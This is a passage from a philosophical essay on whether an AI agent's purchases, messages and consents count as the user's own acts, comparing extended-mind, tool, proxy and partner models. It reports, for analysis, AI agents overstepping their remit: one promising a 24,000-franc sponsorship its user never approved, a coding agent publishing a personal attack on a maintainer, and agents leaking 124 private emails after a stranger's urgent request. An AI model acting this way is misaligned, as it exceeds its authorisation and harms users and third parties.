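### Causes that run through someone else's choices

Premises 2 and 3 include the words "in the right way" because of cases that Davidson described. In one, a climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would rid him of both. This thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire and belief have caused the movement that they would justify, but he didn't let go on purpose. Philosophers call such a sequence a deviant causal chain.

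In another of Davidson's cases, a gunman shoots at his victim and misses, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. Unlike the climber, the gunman has acted, since he fired on purpose. But he hasn't killed the man intentionally. One common explanation is that a result is intentional only if it comes about roughly as the person planned, and the gunman didn't plan a stampede.

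In the hardest cases for premise 3, the chain runs through another person's decisions. Christopher Peacocke imagined a neurophysiologist who reads a patient's intentions from her brain and then stimulates her nerves to produce exactly the movements she intended. If the patient had intended something else, her body would have moved differently. Yet it seems wrong to say that she moves her arm, because the neurophysiologist decides each time whether it moves.

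Peacocke concluded that the causal chain from an intention to an action must not pass through another person's intentions. *Natural Agency*, by the philosopher John Bishop, describes a case that makes this condition look too strict. An assistant deliberately holds together the wires that connect a patient's nerves. The chain passes through his intentional act, but the patient still seems to move her own arm.

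Bishop attributed the difference to feedback. People usually control a movement by using information about how it is going, as when someone reaching for a cup corrects her hand on the way. The patient with the wires receives this information, whereas in Peacocke's case it goes to the neurophysiologist. Bishop therefore required that if feedback goes to anyone, it must go to the person whose action the movement is supposed to be.

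*Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance* argues that this condition is not enough. The neurophysiologist could pass all the information on to the patient and still decide every movement. Similarly, an AI agent that copies the user in on its emails gives her feedback, but that feedback gives her control only if she reads it in time and can use it to change what happens next.

Buckareff (2025), in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, asks instead who directs the process. In a case he takes from Derk Pereboom, a man called Plum is about to decide whether to kill a woman. Neuroscientists press a button that makes him reason more selfishly, which ensures that he decides to kill her. Pereboom presents Plum as making the decision, but not freely. Buckareff argues that Plum doesn't make the decision at all, because the process serves the neuroscientists'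 goal and they control how it ends. He draws on the philosopher Berent Enç, who held that a person linked in this way to someone else's decision-making no longer works as an intact system.

Buckareff says that a reliable implant that took over from damaged brain tissue and helped Plum make up his own mind would be different, because it would serve Plum's purposes. But he adds that a device can also take the neuroscientists' place. If its designer has programmed it to carry out the designer's intentions, it undermines Plum's action even though it has no intentions itself. So whether an AI agent really makes choices may not matter much for premise 3.

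An integrated AI agent seems to fall between the cases of the helpful implant and the neuroscientists. It works towards a goal the user set, but the provider's training has shaped how it weighs speed against cost, how readily it makes promises, and when it stops to ask. The user's stored preferences lead to a purchase only in combination with these tendencies, so a different model given the same preferences might buy a different ticket.

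The provider usually has no particular ticket in mind for any particular user, so training the software is not much like pressing a button to make Plum a murderer. It may be more like an upbringing. In one version of Pereboom's story, Plum is selfish because of how his family and community raised him, and Buckareff leaves open what to say about that version. Training would be much more like what the neuroscientists do if the provider trained its software to favour a travel company in return for payment.

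Premise 3 is in trouble because the provider's contribution comes in between the user's preference and the purchase. Contributions from other people aren't a problem in themselves, since everybody acts with abilities and habits that they owe partly to others. But when Otto finds the museum's address in his notebook, he still has to decide to go there. When an AI agent finds that the user likes to travel early, that preference is one cause of the purchase, but the provider's trained model determines what to do about it.

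### Whether a community's practices can settle the matter

A defender of the argument may correctly reply that nobody has said what the right way is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers have no agreed solution to the problem of deviant chains. Keil, in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*, defends Davidson's view that trying to specify the right kind of causal history is hopeless. If he is right, no formula could show whether an AI agent's act has the right causes.

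Mason Cash (2010) argues in *Extended cognition, personal responsibility, and relational autonomy* that thinking and responsibility are communal from the start, and that individual people are only one of many things to which actions can belong. The reasons for an action may belong to a larger whole that includes the person. Cash treats being autonomous as a status that members of a community give to those who meet the conditions in their shared practices. On this view, a purchase made by an AI agent could become the user's own act because people have come to treat it that way.

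This fits some familiar cases. A manager whose secretary stamps her signature on a hundred letters can say she signed them, and people understand what she means. It would also explain why people find AI agents confusing, because the practices around them are new.

But it's hard to believe that just any practice could make an AI agent's act the user's own. Shops might find it convenient to treat everything an agent orders as the customer's own doing. A customer could object that she never wanted the goods and had no chance to stop the order, and her objection seems to make sense even if everyone around her has adopted the practice. Cash's view is more plausible if a community can be wrong about whose act it is, for instance by ignoring how much control a person had. But then the community's practices alone don't determine whose act it is, and the questions about control still need answers.

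### The conflict between trust and monitoring

Control also creates a difficulty within the argument. The stored preferences are good candidates for parts of the user's mind only if she relies on them without checking, as she relies on her memory. But to claim the resulting behaviour as her own, she should have endorsed what moves her and be able to notice when something goes wrong. Checking more strengthens her claim to have made the software's choices, but it also makes the software look more like an adviser than part of her mind.

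One answer, which Tomczyk accepts, is that a person can consciously decide to rely on a device, then use it automatically and check occasionally that it is still reliable. Farina and Lavazza also require the person to adopt the device knowingly. People use many of their skills in much the same way. A practised typist doesn't watch her fingers, but she corrects wrong letters she sees on the screen. Otto's notebook also fits this answer fairly well, because the entries stay as he wrote them.

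An AI agent that a user accepted in March may have changed by June. Its memory grows and may include conclusions about her that she has never seen, and the provider can replace the model. Occasional checks may not reveal much. Clowes and colleagues point out that software can be so easy to use that people hardly notice it, even though they can see little of how it works or what biases it contains. For example, a user who looks through her calendar can see that the agent has booked her meetings, but she may not notice that it always gives the same client the worst time of day.

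The user could also trust the AI agent's memory but check its acts. She might let the agent fill in her address without looking at it, but read each order before approving it. This is sensible and removes the conflict, but it makes the argument from the extended mind unnecessary. Whether or not the stored address is part of her mind, the order is hers because she approved it, just as it would be if a human assistant had filled in the form.

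### A routine reply, the Davos payment and an overnight update

Suppose a user sings in a choir on Thursdays and has told her AI agent to decline invitations for that evening with a short apology. A dinner invitation arrives, and the agent declines it in two polite lines. The user made the rule, still agrees with it, and gets the result she intended. If she says "I turned it down", few people will object. The agent chose the words, but they matter so little that its role resembles that of the assistant holding the wires.

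The extended mind argument works well here, though it may not be needed. Someone who sets up an automatic reply before going on holiday has told her correspondents that she is away, even though nobody thinks the mail server is part of her mind. The simpler explanation is that she arranged for the message to go out and knew roughly what it would say.

The case is different if the invitation is to her brother's wedding. If she had applied the rule herself, she would have seen that this was an exception. The software has followed her instruction exactly, and by making the rule she has turned her brother down. But she hasn't done so intentionally, much as Davidson's man who flips a light switch doesn't intentionally alert the burglar.

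In the Davos case, an extended mind does very little to make the agent's act Heyneman's own. His wish to attend was in his own head. He did not have the sponsorship in mind, and nothing in the reported facts suggests that he had stored any such plan in the software. Premise 1 therefore doesn't help to attribute the sponsorship, which caused the trouble, to him.

The sponsorship also resembles the stampede, because it served a man's goal by a route he hadn't planned. But its success was less accidental, since the software seems to have pursued the sponsorship because it would get Heyneman to Davos, whereas the pigs didn't run in order to kill anyone. This makes the case more like Peacocke's, where the result matches a person's intention because someone else has arranged the match. Heyneman fails Bishop's test as well, because he was asleep when the businessman's answers reached the software.

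A defender could reply that Heyneman's plan was vague enough to include sponsorship. Yao grants that Heyneman's request can be read broadly, and a person who asks for help by any reasonable means has in a way planned for means he hasn't thought of. This might make the emails to strangers his, much as the polite refusal is the choir singer's. The reply is much less convincing for a promise of 24,000 francs, because anyone making that promise for himself would have asked whether he could pay. Heyneman intentionally set the software to work getting him into Davos, but the causal theory gives no good reason to say he intentionally agreed to the sponsorship.

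Suppose a user has told her AI agent to rebook her train whenever there is a long delay. For months it has chosen the next cheap train. One night the provider installs a new model, and the next morning the agent buys a first-class seat on a faster train at four times the price. The user's instruction, her stored preferences and the trains on offer are unchanged, so only the new model can explain the difference.

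If the software is part of the user's mind, such an update is a serious matter. Clowes and colleagues quote a later paper by Vold and Hernández-Orallo, who compare modifying an AI extender to modifying the brain and think it requires informed consent. Clowes and colleagues are less worried about some changes. They imagine someone who relies on an app for facts about women's basketball, but a bug sometimes makes the app give wrong answers. If the app is part of her mind, the company changes her beliefs when it fixes the bug. But she would want the correction, and she might reasonably complain if the company left the mistakes in place.

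A similar distinction applies to authorship. If the old model sometimes booked a morning train when the user needed an evening one, and the new model doesn't, then its purchases follow her instruction more closely and she has a stronger claim to them. But the first-class ticket is less her own than the cheap ones were, because the new model ranks speed above price. This holds whether or not the software is part of her mind. If it is, the provider changed her priorities while she slept, and if it isn't, the extended-mind argument never applied to her tickets.

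But the cheap tickets were not entirely her own work, because the old model also balanced speed against price in a way she hadn't chosen, which happened to suit her. If she notices the first-class bookings and is content to let them continue, the new balance will be about as much hers as the old one was.

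## Other models: tool, proxy and partner

A user might act with an AI agent as a tool, the way a gardener digs a hole with a spade; through it as a proxy, the way a seller sells her house through an estate agent; or alongside it as a partner, the way two friends cook dinner together. We can explain these everyday cases without appealing to an extended mind. Each model fits some of what current AI products do, but not everything.

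### Acting with a tool

On the tool model, only the user acts, and the AI agent is the instrument she uses. Similarly, when a carpenter hammers in a nail, the action is the carpenter's alone.

In the 1960s, the philosopher Joel Feinberg explained why this way of talking can cover even an act's remote consequences. Jones turns a key, which opens a door, which startles Smith, who dies. We can say that Jones turned the key, opened the door, startled Smith or killed Smith, although he made only one set of movements. Feinberg called this the accordion effect, because we can squeeze the description of an act down to a movement or stretch it to include distant effects.

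The tool model works best for a dictated email. The user speaks, the software transcribes and sends her words, and she has written to her sister. If the message hurts her sister, the user has hurt her. Even here, the software may do more than transcribe. Marinus Ferreira's *Technology-mediated communication as co-production between humans and machines* describes a worry that the output of such technology is becoming less a person's own words, delivered by mute tools, and more a collaboration. But a user who reads three suggested sentences and sends them has at least chosen to say them.

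Describing an act to include more of its effects doesn't make it intentional under that description, as with Davidson's man at the light switch. In *AI, proofing, and the meaning of what we do*, Herzog (2025) uses Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a man who moves his arm to pump water, to poison the people in a house, and to overthrow a regime. Herzog asks which of these descriptions the man knows, and which parts of the work he could delegate to people who don't know the rest.

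The tool model also has limits. Ludwig (2017) points out in *Proxy Agency* that you cannot butter your bread by having someone else butter it, because the verb applies only when nobody else's agency comes in between. You can butter it with a knife, though, and presumably with a machine. The tool model therefore depends on classing the AI agent with the knife, which gets harder when the software chooses the means.

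Zhang and Varshney, in *Conceptualizing Agency*, describe a man who draws a robot but has an AI tool produce its arm. If someone asks why he shaded the arm that way, he can only say that the software did it. Watercolour also spreads unpredictably, but a painter can still explain the result by his technique. Zhang and Varshney follow Anscombe in holding that people who act intentionally know what they are doing, and why, without observing themselves. The man with the AI tool has lost some of this knowledge. A full technical explanation might not restore it, because the shading could be mathematically optimal for reasons unrelated to what he wanted.

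How much this loss matters seems to depend on how much the user cares about the choice. Someone who runs a dishwasher has washed the dishes even if she can't say why it sprayed the plates before the cups. A traveller who asks for the cheapest flight doesn't need to know which airline the software checked first, but she would care if the flight landed at three in the morning. The Davos sponsorship is the hardest case for the tool model because the chosen means was a large commitment that most people would want to decide on for themselves.

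Noller (2024), in *Extended human agency*, rejects the idea that AI is just a tool because people take part in how it works, for instance by writing texts that become training data. He regards AI as an extension of human action, bound up with human purposes. That may be true of people in general, but when an agent buys a ticket for a user, the many people who wrote its training data did not buy that ticket by writing it.

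### Acting through a proxy

A proxy is someone or something whose act counts as another's because of an authorisation or a social rule. In *Leviathan*, the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes took his terms for this from the theatre. The actor speaks or acts, and the author, who gave the actor authority, owns those words and deeds. An agreement the actor makes binds the author as if the author had made it himself, but only within the limits of that authority. Anyone who deals with an actor without knowing what authority he has does so at his own risk.

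On this account the Swiss businessman should have found out what the software could promise. Hobbes also has a rule for an actor who only pretends to have authority, which is that the agreement binds the actor alone. This rule is harder to apply to an AI agent, because the agent has no money of its own and nobody can shame it into paying. Hobbes thought that an overseer could represent an inanimate thing such as a church, a hospital or a bridge, though the thing could not be an author. In these cases a person speaks for a thing, but with an AI agent the roles are reversed.

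In 1979 the philosopher David Copp introduced the term "secondary actions" for actions that we attribute to one party on the basis of what another did. A company's announcement is an obvious candidate. Copp held that the representative's act constitutes the principal's. Garcia-Godinez (2026), in *Proxy Responsibility*, objects that it constitutes only part of the principal's act. On this view, when a landlord sells a property through an estate agent, the sale consists of two events, the landlord's authorisation and the agent's execution. This account has the advantage of identifying something the principal does herself, and she can do it in advance. According to Ludwig, in *Proxy Assertion*, a principal may be asleep, unconscious or even dead when his spokesperson speaks. It is harder to claim that a user is guiding her AI agent while she sleeps, but she may still have authorised its action.

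Ludwig explains authorisation by starting with chess. The rules specify how a king moves but not which object is the king, so the players have to settle on the same piece. That piece then has what philosophers call a status function, which it can serve only because the people involved accept that it does, as with banknotes and royal seals. A status role is a status function given to someone who must use her own agency to fulfil it, such as a judge or a spokesperson. The message a spokesperson delivers commits the principal because he has appointed her and because the audience knows this and accepts the practice.

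Many proxies also have discretion. If Ludwig gives someone power of attorney over his investments, he counts as buying and selling shares, but he doesn't intentionally buy the particular shares she picks. This description also fits well when an AI agent books a flight within a user's stated budget. The user has intentionally bought a flight she can afford, but she didn't intend to buy a seat on that particular plane.

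The condition about the audience is less clearly met. The mandate that Ferreira of Wyrde AI relies on concerns only the user and the software, whereas Ludwig's account requires that the people they deal with also know about the arrangement. An airline that receives the user's own password has no reason to think a proxy is involved.

Ludwig's distinction between a spokesperson and a recording helps show what is unusual about an AI agent writing as its user. When Barack Obama's spokesman Kevin Lewis denied that Obama had ordered surveillance of American citizens, he had to use Obama's name, since "I" would have meant Lewis. If an AI agent writes "I accept" from the user's account, readers will take "I" to mean the user and the message to be her own statement. If she has never seen it, they are mistaken about how it came to be written. An email from the AI agent's own address that says whom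 it is acting for is much closer to Ludwig's spokesperson.

A proxy may also have to understand and accept the role. Ludwig's spokesperson must do both, because she has to act in the role on purpose. A prisoner of war has a role he never accepted, but his captors enforce it by threats and don't expect him to act on their behalf. Garcia-Godinez holds that a proxy must be capable of intentional action and must accept the role, so a dog can't be its owner's proxy, even if the owner has to pay for what it breaks. An AI agent can print the words "I accept", but this is very little evidence that it has accepted anything.

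The requirement makes sense because, on Garcia-Godinez's view, when a proxy exceeds her authority, the act is her own and she owes compensation for the damage. Software can't take on that obligation, so an unauthorised promise might belong to nobody. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* raises a related difficulty. Promises and assertions always create commitments towards someone, and the paper argues that treating chatbots as proxies cannot close the resulting gap in responsibility.

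Someone who still favours the proxy model could compare an AI agent to a royal seal. A seal understands nothing, yet its mark on a document could count as the king's approval. A community might similarly agree that a message from a registered AI agent counts as its user's acceptance. But the person who presses the seal chooses the document, and knows, or ought to know, what the king wants. With an AI agent, such an agreement would assign to users some decisions that no person had made.

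A community could adopt such a rule anyway, but the rule might not make the agent's acts the user's own. When a court appoints a guardian to manage a child's property, other people accept what the guardian does in the child's name. Ludwig denies that this is proxy agency, because the child has authorised nothing, and we don't say that the child is buying and selling. So a person hasn't necessarily acted just because someone else acted in their name.

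An agent's understanding seems to matter most where the limits of its authorisation are unclear. If the user has fixed the route, the date and the price, it makes little difference whether the agent buying the ticket understands why she is travelling. At Davos, a human assistant would probably have realised that "get me in" did not mean "at any price". Under the proxy model, we can say that the sponsorship lay outside Heyneman's authorisation, if it did, but it is harder to say whose act it then was.

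### Acting with a partner

On the partner model, the user and the AI agent do something together. Bratman extended his theory of planning to cases of this kind, which he calls shared cooperative activity. Yao restates his account as five conditions:

1. Each participant intends that they do the thing together.
2. Their subplans interlock, so that each intends to reach the goal partly through what the other does.
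3. Each responds to what the other does and intends.
4. Each stays committed to the activity as long as the other does.
5. All of this is common knowledge between them.

In one of Bratman's examples, two people both intend to paint a house together, but one means to paint it all red and the other all blue. They fail to cooperate because their subplans can't both succeed. The subplans don't have to be identical, though. If one painter doesn't care where the paint comes from, the other can decide.

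An AI agent comes closest to meeting these conditions when it plans a trip with an attentive user. She rejects a hotel, the agent suggests another nearer the station, and she adds that she has a bad knee. Yao grants that AI agents behave as if they met three of the conditions. They adjust to feedback, divide the user's goal into steps that fit with hers, and keep the task going over many exchanges. But in Yao's view they fail the first condition, because they don't form an intention to do something together with the user, and the fifth, because they can't share common knowledge. The result is an illusion of shared activity, which is risky because people who think they have a competent partner check its work less.

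Yao mostly asserts these two failures, citing a 2004 paper, and someone who thinks agency comes in degrees could dispute them. An AI agent that represents the trip as a task in which the user has a part might have a thin sort of intention to do it together. Bratman's conditions may also be too demanding. Deborah Tollefsen has argued that young children do things jointly without the grasp of other minds that his account seems to require. But relaxing the conditions might be easier to justify for children than for software, because a child who helps to lay the table plainly wants something out of doing it together.

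Zhang and Varshney offer a different argument against partnership. In a storm, a sailor may haul a rope without knowing why, but he is still taking part in what the crew is doing, because he can rely on the captain to know. They call this "epistemic deferment", a term from the philosopher Ben Laurence. They think nobody can defer to an AI system in this way, since it isn't conscious and so has no understanding to rely on. Much of this argument depends on the claim about consciousness, which they treat as settled, but a more modest point doesn't. The sailor can ask the captain for the reason later, and the captain has to stand by it. If Heyneman asked his AI agent why it had offered a sponsorship, it could produce an explanation, but it would have nothing at stake in whether the explanation was any good.

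The partner model's hardest case comes from a software maintainer's report of February 2026, which Yao discusses. A coding AI agent submitted a change to the maintainer's project and, when the change was rejected, wrote and published a personal attack. Its operator had reportedly left it free to find bugs, propose changes, respond to activity on the code-sharing site GitHub and write a blog. The operator had not read the post before it appeared. The operator and the agent arguably shared a project of fixing software, but not one of insulting anyone. Yao therefore assigns different stages of the incident to different categories, and then bases rules of liability on those categories. The delegation counts as joint planning, while the writing of the attack moves towards what Yao calls autonomous drift.

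The philosopher Sven Nyholm defends a less equal kind of partnership. In a 2018 paper on self-driving cars and military robots, he argued that such machines exercise some agency, but only within a limited domain and under human supervision. He compares this to an adult and a child who rob a bank on the adult's initiative, with the child doing most of the work. They act together, but the adult has to answer for it. To find the human in charge of a machine, Nyholm asks who can start it, stop it or take over from it, whose preferences it follows, who monitors it and who roughly understands how it works.

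This suits an AI agent better than Bratman's conditions do, because it doesn't require the software to share an intention with anyone. But Nyholm's questions can have different answers. The user of a Dot sets its goals and can stop it, while OpenAI trains the model, updates it and understands it far better than the user does. In a 2020 reply to Nyholm, Roos de Jong similarly objected that even after we have found the people involved, it often remains unclear how to divide responsibility among them, particularly when they are not collaborating. A driver and a car maker, for example, may have agreed only on a sale.

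A sleeping user also may not be supervising anything. A manager can be in charge of a night shift from home, but usually because she has left someone there who knows when to call her.

### Four cases compared

The table applies the three models, along with the extension view, to four cases. The insult is the one from GitHub.

| Case | Extension | Tool | Proxy | Partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictated email | The user's own, even without an extended mind | The user's own, as if she had typed it | The user's own: she speaks for herself | The user's own, unless the software wrote much of it |
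| Flight booked to a stated budget | Hers to the extent that her preferences settled the choice | Hers, though she did not pick this flight | Hers, bought through the software | A joint result, with the user in charge |
| Davos sponsorship | Not Heyneman's: he had stored no such plan | His, but unintentionally | Not his, if it exceeded what he had authorised | Not joint: it did not fit his plans |
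| Insult posted unasked | Not the operator's, unless it followed from a policy of his | At most an unintended effect of what he did | Not his, unless he had authorised it | Not joint: he had no part in a plan to insult anyone |

All three models lead to the same conclusion about the email. Under each of them the user bought the flight, but they differ on whether she bought it alone. How much her instructions left open helps to choose between them. If only one flight met her date and budget, a proxy or partner had nothing to decide, and the tool model is enough. If forty flights did, how the software chose among them matters more.

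The verdicts on Davos differ most. Under the tool model, the sponsorship is attributed to Heyneman because it was an effect of what he did, while under the other models attribution depends on whether a plan or an authorisation covered it. Much depends on the exact wording of his request. If he had written "sponsor something if you have to", the sponsorship would have been within his authority and would have fitted his plans, and even under the tool model it would no longer have been an accident. Without such a sentence, the verdict under the proxy model also depends on what the businessman believed about whom he was dealing with. The verdict under the tool model depends on whether the software's selection of a sponsorship was more like a machine running or another person's decision, which is a less factual question.

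The insult is harder to fit into the tool model. A man whose parrot swears at a visitor has not insulted the visitor, unless he taught it to. So whether the insult is the operator's depends on what he told the software to do about critics and whether he had seen it attack people before. Hobbes says that people who give a representative unlimited authority own everything he does, but permission to blog about code is limited. Even an explicit order might not make the insult a proxy action. Garcia-Godinez thinks a principal can authorise only what he could legitimately do himself, so someone who orders a defamatory post is to blame for the order but has not acted by proxy. Hobbes, by contrast, counts a commanded wrong as the principal's own if the actor was bound to obey.

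What the operator does afterwards can also matter. Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, warn against holding people responsible for claims they have not asserted, and when the post appears on Monday night, the operator has asserted nothing. On Ludwig's account of spokespeople, a principal can disown a statement that went beyond his instructions, but if he knows about it and has had the chance to object, his silence may count as endorsement. An operator who reads the post on Tuesday and leaves it up would then be endorsing the insult, although he didn't intend it on Monday.

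## Consent given through an AI agent

An integrated AI agent sometimes gives permission on its user's behalf. It accepts a shop's terms, lets a website track her, or lets a clinic pass on her records. Giving permission differs from buying a ticket because its whole purpose is to change what somebody else may do. Renzo (2022), in *Defective Normative Powers*, gives the example of someone desperate to catch a flight who asks to borrow a car. If the owner says yes, she temporarily gives up her right that the borrower leave the car alone, and he no longer wrongs her by driving it away. Borrowing it could still be a bad idea, for instance if her family needs it that week.

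Philosophers disagree about what an owner has to do to consent to someone borrowing her property. On the mental state view, she consents by deciding to waive her right, and telling the borrower only informs him of that decision. On the behavioural view, she must also communicate the decision, or at least try to. Renzo imagines a father who sees on a security camera that his estranged son is about to take money from his car. The father can't reach his son, but decides to let him have the money so that he won't be a thief. Renzo counts this as consent, but defective consent, because the son acts without regard to his father's decision. Defective consent can leave the other person owing something, such as an apology or an explanation.

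The two views disagree about whether a user has consented when she has decided to say yes but her AI agent fails to deliver the message. They agree that she has not consented when the agent sends a yes that no decision of hers, current or earlier, covers. The behavioural view requires communication in addition to a decision, so even on that view the agent's message alone is not enough.

Consent also has to be valid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* lists three requirements from medicine: the person must be capable of making the decision, know enough about it, and make it voluntarily. The user herself must know enough, even if her AI agent has processed all forty pages of the terms. Some philosophers think a fair chance to find out is enough. On their view, a user may be informed enough if she had access to the software's summary and time to read it before the agent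 sent her consent. A user whose employer threatens to dismiss her unless she gives an AI agent access to her private calendar has hardly agreed voluntarily.

### Why a correct prediction is not consent

An AI agent that knows its user well might predict what she would agree to. Medical ethicists have argued about such predictions for years, because doctors often have to treat patients who cannot decide for themselves. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state after a cardiac arrest. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want artificial feeding to continue.

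Annette Rid and David Wendler had proposed software that would predict such a patient's wishes from surveys of people similar in age, background and other traits. Critics objected that surveys of other people are weak evidence of the patient's own values. Earp and colleagues therefore proposed training a language model on the patient's own emails, posts and health records, so that doctors and relatives could ask it what she would probably choose.

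*From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) cites a review in which relatives misjudged the patient's wishes in about a third of cases. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) reports that an early prototype using somewhat different methods was right up to 70.6% of the time.

Outside medicine, the evidence is more discouraging. In *Digital twins are funhouse mirrors*, Peng, Brucks and colleagues (2026) gave language models people's answers to more than 500 questions and asked them to answer new questions as those people would. The average correlation with the people's real answers was only 0.20, where 1 would be a perfect match. On a separate measure of accuracy, also with a maximum of 1, the models scored 0.748, compared with 0.734 when they had no information about the person. The new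 questions covered topics like privacy and news, which are closer than tube feeding to what an AI agent might have to guess.

Better software may narrow this gap, but a perfect prediction would still not be consent. Funer and Hempeler quote Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who wrote that advance directives, the documents in which people record decisions about their future medical treatment, are "performative, not merely evidentiary". Someone who writes one is making a decision, whereas a prediction is only evidence of the decision she would make. Likewise, even if a neighbour would certainly lend her ladder to anyone who asked, a person who takes it without asking does not have her permission.

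Marco Annoni draws a similar conclusion about patients in *Should artificial intelligence guide surrogate decisions in healthcare?* (2024), arguing that respecting their autonomy takes more than delivering the "right" treatment. If matching a patient's values were enough, a doctor could secretly give a placebo to a fully competent patient who would probably have approved. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues replied in *Respecting formerly autonomous persons* (2025) that a competent patient's current choice comes first, and that prediction should be used only when she can no longer choose. For a patient like S, they think following her values still respects the autonomy she once had, and does so better than relying on other people's view of her interests.

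Their reply is persuasive for S, but it gives little support to an AI agent that consents based on a prediction of what its user wants. A user who is asleep or in a meeting will be able to decide in a few hours, so the justification for guessing what an unconscious patient wants doesn't apply to that user unless waiting would do real harm.

The dispute is partly about what autonomy means. *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, a survey of German doctors, distinguishes autonomy as sovereignty, which requires people to form and express their own decisions, from autonomy as authenticity, which requires only that decisions fit their preferences. Authenticity is a reasonable standard when an agent chooses a hotel within a user's budget, but waiving a right requires sovereignty, because the right exists so that its holder can decide.

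Earp and colleagues also say that their software should not always predict what the patient would have said. If a morbid fear of needles would have made her refuse a drug that fits her deeper values, the software should recommend the drug. That is sensible when the patient is unconscious. But if she were awake and competent, her refusal would stand, so an AI agent built on this principle would sometimes consent to things its user would have refused.

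In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Beatrice Marchegiani (2026) argues that such software is unnecessary if the patient's records show what she wanted, and that people should instead read those records, with their dates and context. If the records don't show this, she argues, the software is unhelpful, because the model fills the gap with patterns from other people while still sounding like the patient. Marchegiani would prefer software that finds the patient's own statements and shows them to the patient's family and doctors. This argument may be a little too simple, because a model could detect a pattern across hundreds of small choices that no single statement expresses. But even a real pattern is only evidence of what the patient would decide.

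Prediction can still help people consent. Earp and colleagues report a suggestion that the software could draft an advance directive for a person to correct and approve while she is well. An AI agent could similarly draft its user's privacy choices, which would become her decisions once she had read and approved them.

### Three consents in one booking

Suppose a user asks her AI agent to book a restaurant table. When she set up the agent, she consented to it acting for her, which includes letting the provider's systems read her messages and calendar. The agent then gives the restaurant consent, in her name, to keep her phone number and a note of her nut allergy. The manager agrees to hold a table for whoever he thinks is asking.

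Agreeing to let an AI agent act for you doesn't settle what it may permit in your name. For example, a user who lets an agent read her email has not agreed to let strangers read it too. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, cites a case in which AI agents disclosed 124 emails containing bank details, medical records and other private information after someone other than the owner presented the request as urgent.

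Some rights belong to other people, and the user can't waive them. If she asks an AI agent to book a meal for six, her permission isn't enough for it to disclose her friends' allergies. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) raises this problem for bystanders, who may be affected by an AI agent's actions without ever interacting with it.

### Terms, personal data, surgery and sex

How far a standing instruction can serve as consent depends on what it permits. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the case for requiring consent procedures gets stronger as an intervention becomes riskier, more controversial, or more physically intimate.

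Clicking "I agree" on a shop's website is among the least demanding forms of consent. In *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, Stern and Greenwood warn companies that a shopping assistant might violate terms that neither the assistant nor the company has read. Customers who click for themselves seldom read the terms either. They express, roughly, a willingness to accept whatever such shops normally ask, and a standing instruction to an agent can express that just as well. The instruction could even be better than a click if it tells the agent to stop at subscriptions that renew automatically.

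Neither the agent's click nor the user's instruction shows that she really agreed to a term that would surprise her. Current systems also do little to bring such terms to anyone's attention. According to *Anumati* (2026), the common protocols for connecting AI agents to services cover whether an agent may use a service, but not the terms of using it. Whether the user morally consented does not settle whether the resulting contract legally binds her.

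Consent to the use of personal data must meet a stricter standard. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation defines it as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of the data subject's wishes", which the person gives by a statement or a clear affirmative action. Silence and pre-ticked boxes don't count, and withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. Data can also be used lawfully on grounds other than consent. For example, the restaurant can hold a phone number because it needs one for the booking.

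An instruction to "share whatever sites ask for" is neither specific nor informed. If a user tells her AI agent that her running club may email her race results, she has named the recipient, the data and the purpose, and the agent only passes on her statement. That seems to fit the definition, although the definition does not mention software that acts for people. Agreement that the agent infers from her past behaviour fits badly, because she has indicated nothing.

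A standing refusal is much easier to justify than standing consent. An instruction to reject all optional cookies can cover thousands of websites the user has never heard of, because refusing leaves her rights unchanged. Similarly, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that in medicine, a patient's refusal of an intervention often counts even when she lacks the information or capacity to give valid consent.

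An advance directive is a kind of standing instruction about medical treatment, but it takes effect when the patient can't decide. If she can, her doctor should ask her. Australian Emergency Law (2021), a legal blog, discusses a patient who tells a nominated delegate "you decide". Its author would want the patient to confirm the delegate's decision as her own. Patients can appoint someone to consent for them, but according to LSU Law's *Proxy Consent*, that person must be a legally and medically competent adult, which rules out software.

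Wrigley explains in *Consent for others* that a very specific directive seldom fits what happens, while a very general one is hard to apply. An AI agent might therefore seem useful for interpreting directives, but the more it has to interpret, the less the patient has decided. Human proxies can respond to events the patient didn't foresee, but Wrigley argues in *Proxy consent* that even they end up judging what is best for her, which makes them advisers without the moral authority to decide on her behalf. If that is right about a spouse of forty years, software has an even weaker claim to that authority. It can book a blood test, but the patient herself gives consent by holding out her arm to the nurse.

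Nobody can consent to sex by standing instruction, because a person must be free to stop at any moment and her partner has to pay attention to what she wants now. English courts treated marriage as a standing consent to sex until 1991, and few people would defend that rule today. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions one explanation of why the rule was wrong, that nobody can waive the right not to be under another person's arbitrary control. An AI agent may arrange a date and even tell its user's partner that she is looking forward to the night. He would learn something about her hopes, but he would not have permission until she gave it herself.

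### Whether the AI agent's yes is the user's yes

If an AI agent were literally part of its user, its saying yes might seem to count as her saying yes. This view gives the right answer in the running club example, but her earlier decision is enough to explain that answer, as it is with the automatic holiday reply.

The claim matters more where the user has decided nothing and the software relies on her stored preferences. Even if the extended mind thesis is true, it doesn't show that she consented. By the parity principle, a preference in the software should count as much as the same preference in her head, but a preference in her head is not consent. A man can be happy for his neighbour to use his garden without having said or decided that she may.

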